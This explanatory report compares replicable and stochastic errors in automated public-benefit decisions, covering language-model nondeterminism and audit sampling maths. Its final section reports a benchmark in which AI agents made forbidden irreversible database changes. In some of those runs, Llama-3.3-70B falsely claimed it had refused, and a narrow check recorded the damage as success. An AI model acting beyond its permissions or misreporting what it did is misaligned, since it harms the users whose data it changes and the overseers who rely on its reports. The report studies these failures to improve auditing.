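# Are Replicable Errors Easier to Catch than Stochastic Ones in Automated Public Decisions?

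## How benefit and tax decisions are automated and checked

Public authorities use software to work out benefits, assess tax and process asylum claims. Some of it only adds up figures, while some reads a claimant's papers and proposes an outcome. All of it sometimes makes errors, and who discovers an error depends partly on what kind it is.

Suppose someone earns £13,000 between April and September and nothing afterwards, then claims a low-income benefit that October. The agency's software divides the yearly total by 52 and gets a weekly income of £250, which is too high to qualify. The formula produces the same refusal however often an official enters the case, and it also misstates the income of every other claimant with irregular earnings. Now suppose the agency gives the same file to a language model, which is software that reads and writes text and can give different outputs for the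 same input. In seven runs out of ten, the model dates the earnings correctly and recommends payment, but in the other three it misses the September end date and recommends refusal. Because the claimant's letter is based on a single run, it could give either decision.

The formula's mistake is a replicable error, meaning that the same case produces the same wrong result every time. The language model's mistake is a stochastic error, which appears on some runs and not on others. Which is easier to notice, prove, trace to everyone affected and correct? Anyone with access to the system can reproduce a replicable error on demand, so that is the natural guess. But such an error can also go unnoticed inside the agency, because a formula that treats everyone alike can look like a policy working as intended, and nobody receives an occasional correct answer that might reveal the fault.

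Real language models behave like the invented one in this example. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on 500 legal questions and found unstable answers on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of them. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured opposite parties and found no unsound analysis; the answers weighed the arguments differently. Those models are now old, but newer ones still vary, and they also make replicable errors. In a test reported in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled 30 points in ten contracts twelve times each, under four versions of the task. It labelled 21 points correctly every time, labelled four wrongly in the same way every time, and changed its answers on the other five. So you cannot tell which kind of error you are dealing with from the kind of system an agency uses.

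### Three kinds of system

Governments and researchers classify these systems differently. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, in *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard*, separates known business rules from algorithms derived from data. AUTO-WELF (2025), a European research project, separates static, rule-based systems from dynamic ones such as chatbots that use language models. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, use five classes, based on what each kind of system lets an official, a citizen or an auditor do. Three kinds are enough for this report.

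A rule-based system applies conditions and formulas that people wrote. It is deterministic, so the same version always gives the same output for the same input, and anyone who has the formula can predict the result. Frota (2026), in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gives the example of Portugal, where a public website lets people calculate their entitlement in advance with the same legal formula that the administration applies. However, Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for any person to follow, and that a rule that looks neutral can still treat one group unfairly. Their example is a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

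To build a learned model, developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a fitting procedure chooses the weights in the scoring formula that best reproduce those outcomes. In a simple regression, an auditor can look up the weight on each fact about a claimant, but nobody can do this in any useful way for a large neural network. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, auditors then have to work indirectly, by feeding in cases and studying the outputs.

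Language models are learned models too, but developers train them on general text, and the agency then directs them with written instructions. An outside company usually controls the model and its training data, so even the agency cannot inspect them fully. Language models also readily produce explanations of their output, but these can mislead anyone checking a decision. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such an explanation may not reflect what the output was based on.

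Frota, of the International Labour Office, distinguishes legislated formulas, statistical models and machine learning, and writes that they "each fail differently and must be contested differently". Disclosure may be enough for someone challenging a formula, but someone challenging a fitted model also needs error rates and some account of the training data.

### What the systems do, and where an official can step in

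The OECD paper *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance* describes automated tasks ranging from informing people about benefits, through deciding eligibility and finding undue payments, to notifying claimants of the result.

**Calculating entitlement** is mostly a matter of applying rules. Zajko (2023) observes in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* that simple rules suit eligibility screening, whereas learned models are better at finding patterns in data. Of the automated tasks, this one also leaves officials the least discretion. They can correct a wrong input and may be able to override the result, but a routine case can go straight through to a payment or a letter. Scholars of public administration describe a shift from street-level to system-level bureaucracy, in which the discretion clerks once used case by case is now built into software.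 In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 permits computers to make benefit decisions and presumes that a human is responsible for operating them, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that automations at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, had handled 44.46 million claims, a figure that covers every type of automation.

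Learned models are usually used to **select cases for investigation**. Since about 2022 the DWP has used one to score new claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and staff review the claims that score above a threshold. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the model was still in use in April 2026. Officials formally keep full control, and ALAIT (2024), an Austrian project, notes that clerks typically oversee predictive systems and can intervene at any time. But reviewers see only the flagged claims, so they can hardly tell from their own work whether the model flags the wrong people. A flag can also mean lost time and extra paperwork for the claimant, even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

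**Summarising files** saves time only if officials mostly don't read the originals, even though they can. If a summary omits a fact, an official reading only the summary may not notice. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) gives some idea of how much can be omitted. Two runs of one model over the same 50 court judgments identified the same legal issues with an agreement score of 78.3%, where 100% would mean identical lists; two human experts reached 88.1%. On the legal references attached to those issues, the two runs scored 73.2% and the experts 97.1%. These figures may not apply to benefit files. In child welfare, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models were useful for extracting signals from case documents but did not replicate how caseworkers reach decisions.

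Automated tools can also **draft or make the decision**. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nevada's unemployment agency has used a language model to gather data on a claim and recommend an outcome, which a member of staff can take into account. During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a machine-learning model that could release a held claim for payment but had to leave every possible refusal to staff. A wrong output could therefore pay someone who was not eligible or leave an eligible person waiting, but it could not by itself turn anyone down.

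The value of human oversight in these arrangements is disputed. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) defines oversight as actual power to intercede in the system's operations and decisions. Frota warns that oversight can easily become a rubber stamp, because a caseworker who is formally in the loop may lack the authority, time, information or incentive to object. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly quotes the DWP's risk assessment of a tool that suggests a matching medical profile for a disability claim. In it, the department accepts that the agent's decision means less if the agent simply adopts the suggestion. Staff cuts also make oversight harder. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable"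 for lack of resources. The remark concerned IT work, not benefit decisions, but pressure on staff time is not limited to IT.

### Who can catch an error

Several people and bodies might find a mistake that the official missed. They differ mainly in how many cases they see.

| Who | What they look at | Cases in view |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The decision letter and their own records | One |
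| Adviser, such as a welfare-rights worker or tax agent | Clients' letters and papers | Dozens or more, often of a similar kind |
| Internal reviewer | The agency's own file on a disputed decision | One at a time |
| Tribunal | The facts and the law afresh, which lawyers call merits review | One at a time |
| Court | Whether the decision, or the rule behind it, was lawful | One, or a group that sues together |
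| Ombudsman | Complaints of bad administration | One at a time, though similar complaints may pile up |
| Auditor | A sample of decisions or payments | Many |
| Journalist | Whatever claimants, staff and documents disclose | Several, seldom a fair sample |

The affected person knows the facts of the case best but knows little about the system that decided it. British claimants have a right to a written explanation of any decision that they can appeal. However, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) observes that the explanations applicants receive in practice rarely contain the reasoning behind an automated result. The claimant with the £13,000 can see that £250 a week is wrong, but the letter will not show whether the error came from a formula, a typing slip or one bad run of a language model.

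In an appeal, a better-informed person reviews the same single case. A tribunal can correct the claimant's income without looking at the formula, and Ho and colleagues think individual appeals probably do little to improve the accuracy of the whole system.

Auditors review many cases, but they classify errors using categories designed for other purposes. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates fraud and error by sampling, and the benefits it sampled in 2025-26 made up 91% of its benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The department attributed £1.1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments to "official error", which covers mistakes by public bodies rather than claimants. These categories do not distinguish software faults from clerks' mistakes. In the United States, the Department of Labor draws a random sample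 of 60 to 100 unemployment decisions from each state every quarter and scores each one for fact-finding, application of the law and written reasons. For food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), federal reviewers measure wrong payments and improper refusals separately. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports a payment error rate of 10.62% in fiscal 2025. States with high rates will soon have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Ho and colleagues report that 45% of denials in 2023 were improper, a measure that includes procedural faults. The federal agency does not penalise states for improper refusals, so a state would face no penalty if its automated system refused too many people.

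Auditors and agencies can also compare results across groups, which can reveal errors that don't show in any single claimant's file. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that when the DWP did this for its Universal Credit advances model, it found that the model sent too many older claimants and non-UK nationals to review.

Some warnings come from people with no formal checking role. A member of Congress said that some staff at the US veterans' department had reported claims tools producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). In Michigan, staff use an AI tool to review SNAP cases line by line before payment. A civil-liberties group has asked for evidence that the tool works, and whether it makes more mistakes on complicated or second-language applications (Michigan Public,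 2026, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*). Outsiders often have little information about such tools. In September 2025, six of the nine automated welfare tools listed on a British public-interest register had a low transparency rating there.

### Four stages from error to remedy

An error must pass through four stages before the people it harmed are fully compensated, and it can pass one stage without passing the next.

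The first is noticing a sign, even a crude one, that results may be going wrong. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, the head of the non-profit Code for America suggests watching for sharp drops in the number of people found eligible. Such a drop could come from a change in the software, the law or the economy.

Proving an error is harder than noticing one. Someone has to show, to the standard that an agency, tribunal or court requires, that a particular result was wrong and what produced it. The veterans' staff who reported bad information had noticed a problem, but proving it would take the input, the output and the right answer for specific claims. Even when both sides agree there was an overpayment, they may dispute its cause. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018-19 that the DWP blames claimants for misreporting income from other benefits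 when the department already has the figures in its records. Failure to consider such income led to an estimated £62 million in overpayments in 2025-26.

The next step is to find everyone affected. An agency can lose an appeal, pay the person who appealed, and keep applying the same formula to everyone else. To find the others, it needs to have kept its records and to have a description of the fault that it can match against them.

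The last stage is redress, which means correcting the wrong decisions and repaying or compensating people. A complete list of the people affected does not guarantee redress. Time limits may have expired, some people will have moved or died, and the law may allow back-payment of the benefit but no compensation for rent that went unpaid in the meantime. Axios notes that people wrongly denied benefits can go months without compensation even after they regain eligibility.

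The stages do not always run in order, since an agency may settle with claimants without admitting fault. But they show how the two opening cases differ. Once someone has proved the fault in the averaging formula, the agency can search its records for claimants with irregular earnings and recalculate each claim. If the language model was at fault, the agency would have to work out which claimants got a bad run, and running their files again might not reveal the error.

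## What makes an error replicable, systematic or stochastic

How often the system gets a claimant's file wrong determines what a second run of that file can reveal. The error probability of case x, p(x), is the share of runs on which the system gets the case wrong when its version, its instructions and the file stay the same. An error is replicable when p(x) is 1 and stochastic when p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. For the claimant who earned £13,000, p(x) was 1 with the averaging formula and 0.3 with the language model.

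An investigator has to estimate p(x) by running the case repeatedly and counting the wrong answers. Ten wrong answers in ten runs would be quite likely even if p(x) were 0.95. So people usually call an error replicable when it has occurred in every run so far.

An overall error rate averages p(x) over many cases, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Suppose one agency's system is always wrong about the same 100 of its 1,000 claimants and always right about the rest, while another's has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of its 1,000 claimants wrong. Both have an error rate of 10%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents and proposes a separate measure, outcome consistency. The score for each task is (2s − 1)², where s is the success rate over repeated runs, and the overall score is the average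 across tasks. The first agency would score 1, the maximum, and the second 0.64. A high score doesn't show that a system is accurate, because a case that always fails counts the same as one that always succeeds.

### Comparing kinds of case

Whether errors are systematic is a separate question, which you answer by comparing the average p(x) for one kind of case or person with the average for others. The four invented systems below each make about 100 mistakes per 1,000 claimants.

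| System | Who gets a wrong result | p(x) | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | The 100 claimants with irregular earnings | 1 for them, 0 for everyone else | Replicable and systematic |
| Frozen fraud score, biased against one group | 60 of the group's 200 members and 40 of the other 800 claimants | 1 for those 100 people, 0 for everyone else | Replicable and systematic |
| Language model that errs at random | About 100 people, mostly different ones on each pass | 0.1 for everyone | Stochastic, not systematic |
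| Language model that errs at random, but more often for one group | About 60 of the group's 200 members and 40 of the other 800, mostly different ones on each pass | 0.3 in the group, 0.05 outside it | Stochastic and systematic |

An auditor who sees one decision per claimant would find the same disparity in the biased fraud score and the biased language model, with wrong decisions for 30% of the group and 5% of everyone else. To tell the two systems apart, the auditor would have to rerun all the files. The fraud score would pick out the same 100 people again, while the language model would pick out mostly different ones. Rerunning one person's file, however many times, would not show whether either system is biased.

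An error can also be replicable without being systematic. If a clerk types the wrong birth date into one pension record, the software will refuse that pension every time, but nobody else is affected.

### Why the type of software does not settle it

Once developers have trained a learned model, they can freeze its weights. Scoring a claim is then only arithmetic, so the same claim gets the same score. Even models that customers reach over the internet can come close to this. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five decision models, which are learned models that return a choice and a probability, by sending each one the same 50 items twice. Four repeated their choice on every item, and the fifth did so on 96% of them.

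When such a model does vary, the claimants at risk are those close to a cut-off. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one decision model judged five times whether answers met marking criteria. On one set of answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed, all in cases where the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. A fraud score with the same small variation would treat almost all claimants consistently, but chance would decide the outcome for a few borderline ones.

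Language models can also be wrong with complete regularity. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, where A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven of 68 scenarios under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers ran those seven another ten times each and got no correct answer in 70 attempts. The mistakes all ran in one direction, rejecting applicants who qualified. (All three researchers work for a company that is developing a rule-based alternative, though the 70 failures don't depend on how well that alternative works.)

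Rule-based software can fail irregularly, because its input includes everything it reads while it runs. Suppose an entitlement program asks a tax database for last month's earnings and fills in zero if no reply arrives within five seconds. On a busy morning the reply comes too late, and the program overpays a claimant. An auditor who enters the same claim that evening gets the right amount and finds nothing wrong. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists live databases, clock times and timeouts among the reasons why AI agents behave differently from run to run, and ordinary programs depend on the same things.

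### Why a language model's output varies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in a cycle that Hydari and Iqbal describe. The model takes in the text so far, including its instructions, the claimant's file and whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The cycle then repeats with the new token added to the text.

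A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the top scores. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e (about 2.718) raised to the difference in their scores divided by the temperature. If "eligible" scores 2.0, "ineligible" scores 1.2 and these are the only possible tokens, the model writes "eligible" 69% of the time at temperature 1 and 83% of the time at temperature 0.5. Draws made before the verdict also matter, because a model that happens to begin with "earnings ended in September" will probably reason differently from one that begins with "earnings this year were £13,000".

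The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, a run is repeatable if the model, the text, the settings, the generator's state and the numerical environment are all the same. An agency could in principle replay a bad run exactly if it had recorded all of these and could restore them.

At temperature zero, the model always writes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, but its output often still varies between identical requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Services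 process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The scores then differ in their last digits, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that this can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is still deterministic in a sense, since an identical set of requests would produce identical outputs. But no user controls what other users request, so a claimant's result could depend on how busy the service was when the agency submitted the file.

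Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, isolated this effect on a private server by sending 70 prompts to an open model, Gemma 4 31B, from eight senders at once. With a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 350 outputs were identical to those from a one-at-a-time run. Without it, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the model's verdict varied on five. The setting added 18% to the running time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. This slowdown may be one reason why, according to *LLM-42* (2026), providers largely reserved deterministic operation for debugging and verification. Many current services don't offer temperature zero. Of the 14 commercial deployments that Suzuki tested in October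 2026, eight rejected temperature zero and four accepted it but, according to the provider's documentation, ignored it.

Small changes of wording are another source of variation. Strictly, a reworded file is a new input with its own p(x), but a claimant who writes "my job ended" instead of "I stopped work" usually has the same case in law. How much wording matters seems to depend on the task. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models classify 1,260 public comments on a food-benefit rule, using five versions of the instructions. Accuracy on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule stayed between 92% and 97%. The themes the models named changed much more. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, a model's lists under two different wordings overlapped by only 0.13 on average. That figure overstates the effect of wording, because it counts synonyms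 as differences and each version ran only once per model. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that adding emotional stories to immigration cases governed by clear-cut rules shifted outcomes by 0.8% overall across eight models, and not at all on the asylum filing deadline.

Run-to-run variation can easily be mistaken for an effect of wording. In the contract-labelling test from *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, repeating the same task changed between six and nine of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 90 labels, while altering the amount or order of the output requested changed between five and seven.

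Finally, providers update their models, sometimes without changing the name. Simpson and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 96.6% to 100% on a set of insurance rules between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and version name. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's seven failures had also disappeared by April. Outsiders may be unable to tell an update from ordinary variation. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 deliberately flawed problems in three runs, then only 12 about a day later. The researchers could not establish whether the provider had changed the model or the model varied more than the first three runs had shown.

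### How much the answers vary

The instability figures for legal questions come from a demanding test. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* used 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, each condensed into five paragraphs. It put each question 20 times to Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 at temperature zero, and counted the question as unstable for a model if even one of the 20 answers named a different winner. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, so most of the instability was specific to a model. OpenAI's o1, which always runs at temperature 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received. Most benefit claims are easier than these appeals. Where judges disagree, there may be no agreed right answer from which to calculate p(x), even though the models' answers do vary.

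*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on real records from homelessness services in St. Louis. The models compared pairs of households using questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, and an algorithm turned their judgments into a ranking of who needed housing help most. Each model went through the whole process twice. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings about 0. Llama's correlations were 0.25 for adults, 0.13 for families and 0.20 for young people, and DeepSeek's were 0.48, 0.28 and 0.03. A household near the top of one ranking could easily have been far down the other.

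But some of that disagreement may come from the procedure, because each ranking used a random 40% of the possible pairs. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, simulates this effect. Rankings built from separate random fifths of one fixed set of judgments agreed only moderately, at about 0.55, and agreement rose to 1 when every ranking used all the judgments. In another part of the 2025 study, eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose between the households in ten pairs, ten times per pair. They mostly gave the same answer each time they saw a given pair, but the principle behind the answers varied between pairs, with the same model favouring the needier household in one pair and the household more likely to benefit in the next.

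*Can LLMs Rank?* also separates two kinds of inconsistency. A model can contradict itself within one run, by placing household A above B, B above C and C above A, or it can produce a coherent ranking on each run but a different one each time. The team tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the St. Louis records and on emergency-department visits. Llama contradicted itself least on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings changed least between runs on all four, even though Qwen contradicted itself most on three of them. Pokharel and colleagues add that neither measure can detect a model whose bias is perfectly consistent.

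These are small models, but the leading ones vary too. Suzuki tested seven models, each through two online services, sending each of 70 prompts five times a day on two days. Each prompt asked whether a medical-device document met a stated requirement, much as a caseworker might check evidence against a condition of entitlement. Twelve of the 14 deployments gave different verdicts on repeats of at least one prompt.

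| Model | Prompts with a changed verdict within one day, of 70 (two services) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 and 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 and 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 and 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 and 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 and 0 |

On one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts within each day, but one or two of them changed from one day to the next. The evidence that models cited varied more than their verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its verdict on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. Suzuki, whose company built the deterministic system that the paper later tests, measured only whether answers repeated, not whether they were correct.

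Other recent tests found widely varying rates of instability. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had models compare pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro decided a simulated accident case according to the law on every run, regardless of where the accident happened or how sympathetic the parties were. That fits the immigration results, since both experiments used rules with a clear answer. Instability seems to be worst where the model has to weigh evidence.

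*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) comes closest to showing replicable and stochastic errors side by side. GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 research records twice under the same procedure, and 316 of them belonged in the review. The first run missed 55 of the 316 and the second missed 54, but only 40 records were missed both times. Another 29 were missed in one run but not the other, which the similar totals don't show. Two runs can't prove that p(x), the probability of a miss, was 1 for the 40 records, but it was clearly between 0 and 1 for the 29.

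### The argument for replicable errors

The natural guess that replicable errors are easier to catch rests on four premises.

1. A system that repeats an error gives many people the same wrong result, so sooner or later somebody notices.
2. Anyone with access to the system can reproduce the error, and the reproduction serves as proof.
3. The error defines a class of people whom the agency can find in its records and repay.
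4. Stochastic errors lack all three advantages: their victims are scattered, a second run may come out right, and the affected files need have nothing in common.

Engineers have reasons to think replicable errors are easier to catch. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically. Suzuki argues that when output varies from run to run, a changed result after a software update may be ordinary variation, so nobody can identify which individual assessments the update affected.

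Still, each premise requires more than p(x) = 1. The pension refusal caused by a mistyped birth date is perfectly replicable, but it happens to one person, so there is no pattern to notice. Many similar complaints come from systematic error, which a language model can also produce. Even then, someone has to know that the shared result is wrong to catch the error.

Reproducing an error requires the version of the software that made it. In March 2026, the failures that Simpson and colleagues found were as regular as those of any formula, but by April a claimant could no longer have demonstrated most of them. An agency that kept its old software, or full records of each run, would be in a much better position whichever kind of error it had.

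An agency can search its records for irregular earnings, but a replicable error may have no simple description to search for. The biased fraud score wrongly flags the same 60 of a group's 200 members each time it runs, and there may be no simple way to describe which members those are.

Stochastic errors also have one advantage that the fourth premise leaves out. If a case has a single right answer and a system gives two different answers to it, a checker can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer. Comparing the two GPT-5.4 runs exposed the 29 records in this way. The runs agreed on the 40 records they both missed, so the researchers could identify those errors only because they already knew which records belonged in the review.

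## What sampling, test cases and repeated runs can detect

An auditor can check a decision system by running the same files twice, as in the GPT-5.4 screening test, by re-deciding a random sample of past cases, or by entering test cases with known answers. Each check detects some kinds of error better than others, and a worked example shows by how much.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 benefit decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. In world A, the software uses the averaging formula and always wrongly refuses the same 2,000 claimants, all of whom have irregular earnings. In world B, a language model makes the decisions, and the probability of error, p(x), is 0.02 for every case. About 2,000 people a year get a wrong decision in either world.

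| Check | Chance of finding an error in world A | Chance of finding an error in world B | Does the checker need the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 150 past decisions | 95% | 95% | Yes |
| One test case with irregular earnings | 100% | 2% | Yes |
| 100 cases, each run twice | 0% | 98% | No |

**Sampling** works equally well for replicable and stochastic errors, because the auditor sees only one decision per claimant. Each sampled decision has a 98% chance of being right, so the chance that all 150 are right is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. Even if a sample contains no errors, the agency could still be getting nearly 2,000 decisions a year wrong.

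On average, a sample of 150 contains three errors, and those three files are enough to tell the two worlds apart. In world A, all three claimants have irregular earnings. If 2% of claimants in world B also have irregular earnings, the chance that all three errors fall on them is 0.02³, or eight in a million. The auditor could also rerun the three files. In world A they would all come out wrong again, while in world B each would have a 98% chance of coming out right.

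A single test case with irregular earnings exposes the averaging formula, however few people the formula harms. If it harmed only 50 of the 100,000 claimants, a sample of 150 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one of them, and the auditor would need a sample of about 6,000 to raise that chance to 95%. But somebody has to think of testing irregular earnings, since a hundred test cases with steady wages would all pass. In world B, the choice of case doesn't matter, but a tester would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

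In world B, two runs of a case disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92%. If the auditor runs 100 cases twice each, the chance of seeing no disagreement is 0.9608¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. In world A, the software gives the same result every time, so repeated runs can't reveal its errors.

Sampling needs only the agency's records. For test cases and repeated runs, the auditor must also be able to run the system. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least this "black-box" access, meaning they can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs without seeing how the system works. Claimants and their advisers rarely have this access.

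### When one group suffers more errors

In world C, the language model gets 6% of one group's cases wrong and 2% of everyone else's. How many decisions would an auditor have to check to notice the gap?

Suppose the auditor checks n decisions from the group and n from other claimants. The observed gap between the two error rates varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √((0.06 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.98) / n), or √(0.076 / n). At the usual 5% significance level, the auditor reports a gap only if it is larger than 1.96 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the true gap of 0.04, that gap must be about 2.80 standard deviations (1.96 plus 0.84). Solving 0.04 = 2.80 × √(0.076 / n) gives about 373 cases per group. If the error rates were 3% and 2% instead, the auditor would need about 3,800 per group.

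The 5% and the 80% are choices about how often to risk each kind of mistake. With these values, the auditor would wrongly accuse one fair system in 20 and miss a gap of this size one time in five. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If auditors start by assuming that a system is fair, small samples favour the agency.

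In practice, samples are often small. The US Department of Labor's quarterly review of 60 to 100 unemployment decisions per state would have a 70–87% chance of including at least one error if 2% of decisions were wrong. But if a group makes up 5% of claimants, a year of those reviews would include only 12 to 20 of its members. A simple random sample would need about 7,500 decisions to include 373 of them. Auditors can sample the group separately if the records show who belongs to it. Rerunning a few members' files many times is a poor substitute, because p(x) probably varies within the group and the reruns would mostly measure how hard those files are.

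*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested what helps an auditor estimate such gaps. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps between two groups, then trained neural networks to estimate each gap using 4 to 100 queries. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal workings did. The classifiers had only five inputs each, so the exact trade-off may not carry over to a benefits system. But an agency that refuses to disclose its model could still let auditors run many more cases through it.

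Continuous monitoring is harder still. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) simulated a monitor that checks whether the harm rate in any group exceeds 15%. It used a cautious rule that stays valid however often someone looks at the results. They tried 18 combinations of group size, distance from the threshold and share of missing outcomes, and the monitor became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four. It took longest where the group was rare, the harm rate was close to the threshold or many outcomes were missing.

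### The checker has to know the right answer

The sampling results so far depend on the checker recognising every wrong decision in the sample. If the checker misses half of all errors at random, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 150 falls from 95% to 78%. Doubling the sample to 300 brings it back to 95%.

World A can be much worse than that if the checker works from the agency's manual. Suppose the manual requires dividing yearly income by 52, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income. The checker will then approve all 2,000 refusals, however large the sample. A test case with irregular earnings will also pass, because whoever wrote the expected answer used the same manual. In world B, a checker using that manual would misjudge only the 2% of files with irregular earnings and could still spot the other errors.

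Behera and Payal prove a general version of this. If a safe system and a harmful one leave identical audit records, any rule that uses only those records must treat them alike. A rule that declines to give a verdict with probability r will be wrong about at least one of them with probability (1 − r)/2 or more. For example, a rule that abstains 20% of the time must be wrong about one of them at least 40% of the time. This applies to an audit based on the faulty manual, because its records would look the same as those of an agency that calculated income correctly.

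### How often one clean run misses a problem

World B's error probability is invented, but researchers have measured similar failures in AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, built AgentRelBench, a test made up of 20 office tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-support databases. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop because a planned change needed a review board's approval. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and counted any irreversible change outside the agent's instructions as damage.

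Khurdi ran nine models through the tasks in 2,128 runs. Every model family caused damage, but no model did so on every run of any task. The highest rate was 12 out of 16 runs.

Khurdi calculated how often a single run would have missed the problem in each pairing of a model and a task that had produced damage at least once. Across 13 pairings from the four models used to develop the test, one run missed the problem 80% of the time on average. For three models held back to confirm the results, the figure was 57.5%. That second figure is underpowered because it rests on only five pairings, and Khurdi had decided in advance that at least eight were necessary.

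Both figures may be too low, because they leave out pairings that can cause damage but didn't in the runs observed. Most tasks had only eight runs per model. A model with a 5% chance of causing damage in each run would cause none in eight runs about two times in three.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on the approval task in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor has an 84% chance of seeing no failure in one run and a (27/32)ⁿ chance of seeing none in n runs. The auditor would therefore need 18 runs of this one task for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. However, 32 runs don't give a very precise estimate of the rate. Khurdi's 95% interval runs from 5.3% to 32.8%, so the number of runs needed could be as low as 8 or as high as about 55.

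A check that looks in the wrong place can miss damage on every run. On the approval task, the three held-back models caused damage in 20 runs, and the simulator's own check recorded 18 of those as successes because it looked only at the fields named in the task, while the agents had changed others. Llama-3.3-70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused to, so anyone grading those runs from the agent's own account would have marked them safe.

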